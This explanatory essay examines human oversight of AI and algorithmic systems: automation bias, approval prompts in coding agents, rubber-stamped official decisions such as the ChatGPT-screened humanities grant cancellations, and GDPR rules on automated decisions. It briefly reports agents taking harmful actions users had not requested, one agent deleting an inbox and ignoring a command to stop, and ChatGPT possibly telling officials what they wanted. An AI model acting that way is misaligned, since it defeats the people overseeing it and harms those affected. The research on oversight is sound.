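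*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies of people who used AI to analyse data and make decisions. Several found automation bias, but others found little or none, and results conflicted even on whether experts showed it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many such contradictions to how researchers set up their experiments, often with vague tasks without realistic context, or with participants who would never use the system. They also found that experts rely less on a system's reasons for a recommendation, because experts can often decide from the raw data.

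Other research has found algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. As Beck and colleagues recount, Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake become reluctant to use it, even when it outperforms people overall. The same person may show both biases, following a machine too readily until its first obvious mistake and too little afterwards. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to later answers. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion people already hold.

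Trials with language models also show people leaving good advice unused. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises three trials in which physicians could use AI for difficult cases. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion first or second, but physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

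The same gap appeared in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (November 2026), a study of voice disorders. Throat specialists diagnosed patients from recordings and other information before examining the throat with a camera. They became more accurate after reading an AI model's assessment but remained less accurate than the model.

These results are good evidence that professionals don't just do what a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that they protect patients from its mistakes. A physician who ignores a third of all advice at random rejects a third of the right answers and still accepts two thirds of the wrong ones. It helps if physicians reject wrong advice more often than right advice, as those using CORA did. They kept their first answer against 65% of CORA's wrong answers and 36% of its right ones.

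### Testing the remedies

A machine's reasons can help people catch more of its mistakes, as many designers hope, but only if the reasons are easier to check than the answer. Otherwise, they mostly make the answer look better. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. They also cite a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

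CORA's sources had a similar effect. When physicians thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice in 77% of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign sources at random, so the answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible.

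The physicians had good reason to trust CORA's answers more when the sources seemed to support them. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians who rated its sources thought they supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. But this trust makes readers especially likely to accept the few wrong answers with convincing sources, and better citations wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

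Another common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice, so that they have their own answer to defend. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the classifier's answer. In the last block, when the classifier was always wrong, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the classifier's answer first. This gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and individuals differed widely, but the result doesn't support the idea that deciding first helps people resist wrong advice.

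The physicians using CORA also wrote down an answer first, and a third of those who were right abandoned it when CORA disagreed. Deciding first may still help people keep their skills, and it gives researchers a record of what each person would have done alone. But it adds time to every case, which gives a busy organisation a reason to drop it.

Warning people that the machine can fail isn't enough either. The students in Skitka's study knew that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice contained planted errors. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

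To change what people gain from checking, Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a chance at a 75-pence bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small or the workers were already trying. They also made some workers enter the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An interface that makes disagreeing more work than agreeing therefore lowers r but raises a. That may suit a company that wants fewer needless corrections, but it means people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes.

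Choosing different reviewers looked more promising. Some of the workers had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who liked AI less caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Their higher accuracy may depend on the advice being unusually bad, since four of the seven suggestions counted in the results were wrong.

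Suppose sceptical reviewers catch 10 more of every 100 wrong suggestions than other reviewers, but wrongly reject 5 more of every 100 right ones. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptics are about 4 percentage points more accurate. When only 5% are wrong, the sceptics are about 4 points less accurate. An organisation with a good model might still want sceptics if the model's rare mistakes are much more harmful than needless corrections, but it would have to accept more errors overall.

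Other experiments also planted errors at a high rate. Half of the altered set of recommendations in Pakistan were wrong, as were 30% of the later mammography suggestions. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. People reviewing a machine that fails once in 500 cases may be less alert when it does, so experiments could underestimate how many of its mistakes reviewers would miss. Experiments could also overestimate that number, since participants may take less care when a wrong click harms nobody.

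Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting failures, because they can monitor results from many patients at once. A classifier that is normally 90% accurate gets six or fewer of ten recordings right only about 1% of the time. So a hospital that compared its classifier's answers with later heart scans could detect a fall to 60% after a few dozen patients, long before most of the doctors in the trial would have noticed. Such monitoring can reveal that a classifier has broken, but it comes too late to correct a wrong answer about the current patient.

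## What approval prompts achieve when software asks before acting

Before a wrapper carries out an action, it can show an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission to take that particular action. The mailbox program, for example, could show the owner `DELETE 2, 3, 5, 8` and the rest of the list, and delete nothing until she clicked "Allow". The model would still choose the actions, but she could easily stop a mistake before it happened. How much this protects her depends on whether she reads the list before she clicks.

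### How users avoid the prompts

Prompts add up quickly during long tasks. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) describe how, when fixing one failing test, Amazon's coding agent Kiro would pause before running the tests, before editing a file, and before running the tests again. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said prompts defeated the point of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

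Most coding agents let users reduce the number of approval prompts. A "don't ask again" button extends one approval to later requests of the same kind. An allow-rule in a settings file approves a class of commands in advance, and users can also turn prompts off entirely. Some allow-rules are broader than they look. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python code, which could delete files or send them to a stranger.

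Many people use these options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who had rules like the Python one. About 62% had used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Giri and Raina put the figure for Kiro at 13.4% of sessions in one week.

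Experienced users switch approval prompts off more often. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Part of this rise may reflect differences between people rather than the effect of experience. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked prompts from the start.

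### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic. Giri and Raina report almost the same rate for Kiro, 97.1%. Kiro asked before 15.8% of its actions, so users refused about 5 of every 1,000 actions. Anthropic suggests that many users approve reflexively, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably routine.

The approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.9%, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. Real users approve 97%, which is lower than the perfect reviewer's rate even though they can't be reviewing more accurately.

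The reason is that people also refuse harmless commands:

share of prompts refused = d × c + (1 − d) × f.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people refuse 3% of all commands. They would be refusing 2.9% of harmless commands if they caught every dangerous one, and 3.0% if they caught none. The approval rate therefore gives a close estimate of how often people refuse harmless commands, but almost no information about how often they refuse dangerous ones, which is the number that matters for safety.

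With these figures, at most one refusal in 30 can concern a dangerous command. Most of the other refusals presumably occur because people dislike how the agent is doing the task, which is a good use of an approval prompt.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But a plan gives users many more things to object to than a single command does, so they would probably reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

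### One dangerous command among harmless ones

To measure c, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous, and the simplest way is to plant one. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

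Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% may be due to fatigue. In a survey about prompts by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful over time. The fall could also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers all along.

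Some testers may also have approved for a sensible reason: they were working on an artificial project, where a destructive command could do them no harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A programmer whose own files were at risk might have looked more closely.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to explain why it was replacing most prompts in its product with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps wouldn't make them safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

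These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands programmers would catch in their own work. Even if the true figure were three times as high, they would still miss most of them. The test is much better evidence than the approval rate, because everyone who approved the planted command made the same identifiable mistake.

Harmful actions do get past approval prompts in real work. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is weak because users chose their own settings, a model graded the harm, and both figures exclude unflagged sessions.

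### When people expect something to refuse

People do much better when unwanted requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

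The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. About 79% of them refused an unnecessary public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unnecessary call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some people would welcome such a call, so not every approval was a mistake.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) draws on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as wiping a disk. Catching threats was easier for players who refused nearly everything. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8%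 did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Share of these that they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wauters's game | About a third of all requests | About two thirds |
| Yan's imaginary day | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic's coding test | One per session | 14% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that rarity causes the mistakes. For instance, Yan described each action in plain language, and players of the game knew they were looking for threats. But the results fit the suspicion from research on automation bias that people become less alert when a machine seldom fails. Anthropic's test is the closest of the three to ordinary use in this respect, because real agents probably propose dangerous commands less often than once per session.

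Yan's results suggest that standing rules may not help people save their attention for the requests that matter. A further 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

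Part of this gap comes from selection, since the people most opposed to an action could ban it in advance, leaving only more permissive participants to answer prompts about it. But the rule-setting group also blocked fewer unnecessary actions overall, about 40% compared with about 60% without rules. Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. Even so, people evidently don't read prompts more carefully just because there are fewer of them.

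### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving each step may have given up supervising the agent, or they may be supervising it differently. For example, a programmer can watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong.

The Anthropic study from February supports the second reading. It measured how often users interrupted Claude per turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. New users interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced users around 9%, which is nearly double the rate but an increase of only about four percentage points. Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded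 from the same data that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

Many users also report in surveys that they supervise their agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards. Respondents may overstate how careful they are, but these answers make it seem unlikely that most users leave agents unsupervised.

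The averages can't show whether the people who switch off prompts are the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their sessions without prompts and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, the same as Anthropic found, even though nobody is supervising the sessions without prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if these users watched no more closely.

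Wu and colleagues found no sign that individual developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they weren't significantly more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about approvals either. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

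People mostly interrupt an agent to get better work out of it. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

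For many mistakes, that kind of supervision works better than a prompt. If an agent chooses a bad design for a program, it may spend several minutes writing code, and anyone watching can stop it and throw the code away. But a command that deletes a database can finish before the person watching has read it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, whereas an approval prompt built into the wrapper would have held back each deletion until she answered.

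The evidence therefore supports a shift towards watching agents, at least among programmers, but it doesn't show that watching replaces approval for actions that are quick and hard to undo. Anthropic adds that programming suits this style of supervision unusually well because people can test and compare code before they release it. A person supervising an agent that sends letters to customers has no equivalent test.

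### Agents built by other companies

Claude Code's records cover only Anthropic's own product. To study agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify each one based on the accompanying instructions and conversation. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

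The 73% figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. When Anthropic's staff checked its classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved. A conversation can contain people's words without those people steering the agent, as when an agent moderates their messages. Involvement also covers much more than approving an action, so the figure doesn't show how many tool calls a person examined beforehand.

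People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps.

Anthropic couldn't link separate requests into sessions, so it couldn't follow an agent from start to finish. It also couldn't see any later review by a customer's employees, or tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test.

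The 0.8% is reassuring about typical actions, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Being able to reverse an action also helps only if somebody notices it was wrong. The mailbox owner can recover her warranty from the bin only if she notices it is gone before the bin is emptied.

### Fewer and clearer requests

A user can read an approval prompt and still not know what the command will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

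*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files (some cases involved both). People who lose files are more likely to write a report than people who don't, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail.

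Better information may help users decide what to approve. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. These developers may simply be more careful. But the mailbox owner would surely learn more from "Permanently delete 140 emails, including one with a warranty attached" than from a list of numbers.

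Software can also ask less often by limiting what an agent can reach. A sandbox is a closed-off area of the computer where commands can run without affecting anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works only if the user has set the boundary correctly, since a sandbox doesn't protect a file whose only copy is inside it.

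In August 2026, Anthropic began passing most approvals in Claude Code to an automated check by default, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Amazon introduced an optional check for Kiro in November. Giri and Raina report that during a week of internal use, the check referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user.

Such a filter could make the remaining prompts more useful. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the filter refers 20 of the 1,000 to a person, including the dangerous one. One prompt in 20 is then for a dangerous command, instead of one in 1,000, so the person has a much better reason to read each prompt. But if the filter wrongly allows the dangerous command, no one gets the chance to refuse it.

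## Official decisions made from scores and chatbot answers

Unlike a programmer who approves a bad command, who usually damages her own files, an official who approves a machine's answer without examining it can harm other people. They can lose a grant, a benefit or a place in a nursing home, and may never learn that a machine was involved.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives and museum projects. The fullest account of how it chose them is a court ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that January to cut spending, drew up the list. Neither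 had any experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff had rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Fox then looked for more grants to end among those marked "not applicable".

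Fox gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of the 1,163 projects, or 91% (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). The words "at all" in the question probably explain much of this, since they work like a very low cut-off on a score. One museum wanted to replace its heating and ventilation system, and ChatGPT answered that better preservation would help provide access to "diverse audiences". Yet it flagged only two of the eleven projects that involved such equipment. It also flagged a series of discussions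 about Chinese American veterans, but not a project for veterans in West Texas.

Judge McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants. Chat models tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested this explanation by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a neutral question.

Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April, McDonald replied that projects should continue if the rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. About three weeks after its first meeting with the agency, DOGE sent the cancellation notices from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only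 about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden remained in place.

### Whose decision it was

McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. Ending them because of the views they seemed to express violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Choosing which grants to cancel by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

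The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon didn't believe it and called his name on the notices a "fig leaf". Fox had prepared the list and overruled McDonald's objections, and McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented citations, and held that a machine's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them.

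This settles who was responsible, but not how much difference ChatGPT made. ChatGPT left 106 projects unflagged, but if only 42 grants survived, as Rogelberg reports, DOGE must have cancelled at least 64 of those 106 too. McDonald also wrote in the email that DOGE wanted to cut grants to reduce the deficit, whether or not they involved DEI. McMahon found that the 1,057 flagged grants ended because of the DEI label alone, but DOGE might well have cancelled many of them without it, in which case ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason for something the officials already wanted to do.

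The reasons still had an effect, because they made the list look as if someone had considered each project, when no one had. Fox decided to follow the answers, just as the hurried mailbox owner decided to delete everything on her list, and no one made a separate decision about the museum's ventilation. The arrangement wasn't a de facto agent in the full sense, since Fox asked about each grant once and no results went back to the model. But ChatGPT's inability to cancel grants itself didn't protect anyone, because Fox followed its answers.

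The ruling also doesn't ban using AI in such decisions. Fox had earlier searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and McMahon objected to that for the same reasons.

McMahon's order restored the grants and barred the government from giving the money, more than $100 million, to anyone else (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, 2026). It didn't require immediate payment (Reader Supported News, *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). The government appealed on 6 July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering the case (Constitutional Accountability Center, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*), so a higher court may still reject her reasoning.

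### How a reviewer becomes a formality

Fox could have overruled any of ChatGPT's answers but did not want to. In other organisations, reviewers might want to disagree, but their working conditions make it difficult.

The most obvious condition is a lack of time. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which the company would pay for the treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

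Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and takes place after treatment. That timing makes a mistake less dangerous, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a medical file. Review times this short are better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high approval rate is.

Employers can also set targets for how closely staff follow an algorithm's predictions. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told its staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and had then narrowed the target to 1%. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. In one case STAT described, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, for which a 1% target would allow a difference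 of about four hours.

UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide and it didn't use the tool to decide coverage. Patients who sued the company alleged that more than 90% of appeals against such denials succeeded. Very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are more likely to, so even if the figure is accurate, it isn't the algorithm's error rate. But it suggests that the reviewers let through some mistakes that were easy to identify.

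Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation puts a subtler pressure on them to agree. The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do about people who may be removed from the country. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, which published them in 2024, show that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The Home Office says the program follows fixed rules and that an official reviews every recommendation.

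Suppose an official handles 60 cases a day and needs five minutes to explain each rejected recommendation. Rejecting one in ten would add half an hour of work a day, while accepting them all would add none. Beck and colleagues saw a similar effect when rejecting a suggestion took extra typing. Requiring reasons can also be useful, since it discourages arbitrary decisions and leaves a record for an appeal. An agency could keep these benefits without favouring the machine's recommendations by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases.

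Finally, a reviewer may have nothing to check the output against. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, although harsh laws and other practices contributed at least as much as the model.

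The people reviewing the humanities grants were in a similar position. Fox had only the description that ChatGPT had just summarised. McDonald knew far more about the humanities, but reviewing 1,400 grants at five minutes each would have taken him about three working weeks, as long as the whole process took.

Several of these conditions can occur together, as they did in Poland. From 2014, job centres there used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

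Niklas later attributed the low figure to clerks' lack of time, their fear of repercussions from supervisors and their belief that the process was objective. The first two were conditions at the job centre, and better training about the limits of algorithms wouldn't have changed them. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the next year.

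### Officials who overrule the machine

Some officials often override the scores they are given. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. They were supposed to release defendants with low and moderate scores without money bail unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson calculated that 90% of defendants would have been released this way if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% were. Judges had followed the recommendations more often just after the law took effect, but gradually went back to their old habits.

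Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that Virginia judges systematically departed from risk scores to be lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, which the scores couldn't include. The judges had a goal besides preventing crime, so departing from the scores didn't necessarily mean they were predicting badly.

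These cases show independence, but not whether people catch the machine's mistakes. Some evidence that they do comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, a program has scored reports from 1 to 20 based on the family's history in county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to calculate some scores from wrong data, and the staff didn't know.

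This created a natural experiment, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff responded to the scores but followed them less often when the displayed score was wrong, even where ignoring a high score required a supervisor's approval. This shows that staff had some ability to tell faulty scores from sound ones in their ordinary work. "Wrong" here means different from what the program would have calculated with the right data, so the study doesn't show that every override was best for the child.

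The staff's departures from the program also affected who was investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the program alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to reject a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black.

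| Decision | What the reviewer knew besides the output | How often the reviewer departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the unemployed, Poland | The person's answers in a short interview | 0.58% of cases |
| Child-abuse reports, Allegheny County | What the caller had said | About a third of cases, according to the Associated Press |
| Bail, Kentucky | The charge and the defendant's record | At least 61% of defendants |

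The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a clerk who changes a profile has a different task from a judge who sets bail. Kentucky judges often set bail by telephone within a day of the arrest, so extra time alone doesn't explain the Americans' rates. An extra step doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing. The judges had to give reasons when they disagreed, and the hotline staff sometimes had to persuade a supervisor.

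Allegheny County differed most clearly in the information its staff had. The program had the family's records but not what the caller had just reported, so the staff could notice when a low score didn't fit a frightening account. The Polish clerks asked the same questions that the software used. The judges instead had secure positions and a long-established view of how to do the job, and nobody was going to discipline them for missing a target. An agency that wants real review could fairly easily give reviewers evidence that the model hasn't seen. Giving a junior clerk the independence of a judge is harder, and the Kentucky results show that independence can also preserve bad habits.

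### When a score counts as a decision

If the law regulates only decisions made by machines, an organisation can avoid it by having a person formally approve the machine's output. Lawmakers and courts have tried several ways to prevent this.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to some contracts, decisions authorised by law and people who have explicitly consented, but people are still entitled to safeguards. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, these include having a person intervene and being able to contest the result.

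Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

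This test helps when one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision. It works less well when a score passes from one organisation to another, as in a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

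The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

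The ruling's test is what usually happens after a given score, regardless of who signs the decision. This is a sensible way to find rubber-stamping, but "almost all cases" can mislead unless one also looks at people with good scores. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores. If it refuses 5% of those with high scores, the score clearly matters a lot. If it refuses 96% of them, the bank is refusing nearly everyone, whatever their score.

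The humanities grants raise this difficulty. The GDPR didn't apply to them, but if it had, it would have protected individual scholars, such as the author who lost $60,000 for a book on the antiquities trade, but not museums or universities. Fox's review would probably have failed the test of meaningful involvement, because he had authority but no relevant competence, and there is no sign that he examined the answers. All 1,057 projects with a "yes" from ChatGPT lost their grants, which suggests that the officials drew strongly on its answers. But at least 64 of 106 projects with a "no", or 60%, lost their grants too. A government lawyer could argue that the officials were hostile to almost all the grants and that the answers changed little.

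SCHUFA also differs from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, because SCHUFA itself decided to score people's creditworthiness, whereas OpenAI supplied a general model and Fox chose the question. The GDPR puts most duties on whoever determines the purpose and means of processing the data, which here would most likely have been DOGE or NEH. McMahon reached the same conclusion about responsibility by asking who had chosen the tool and the criterion.

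### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

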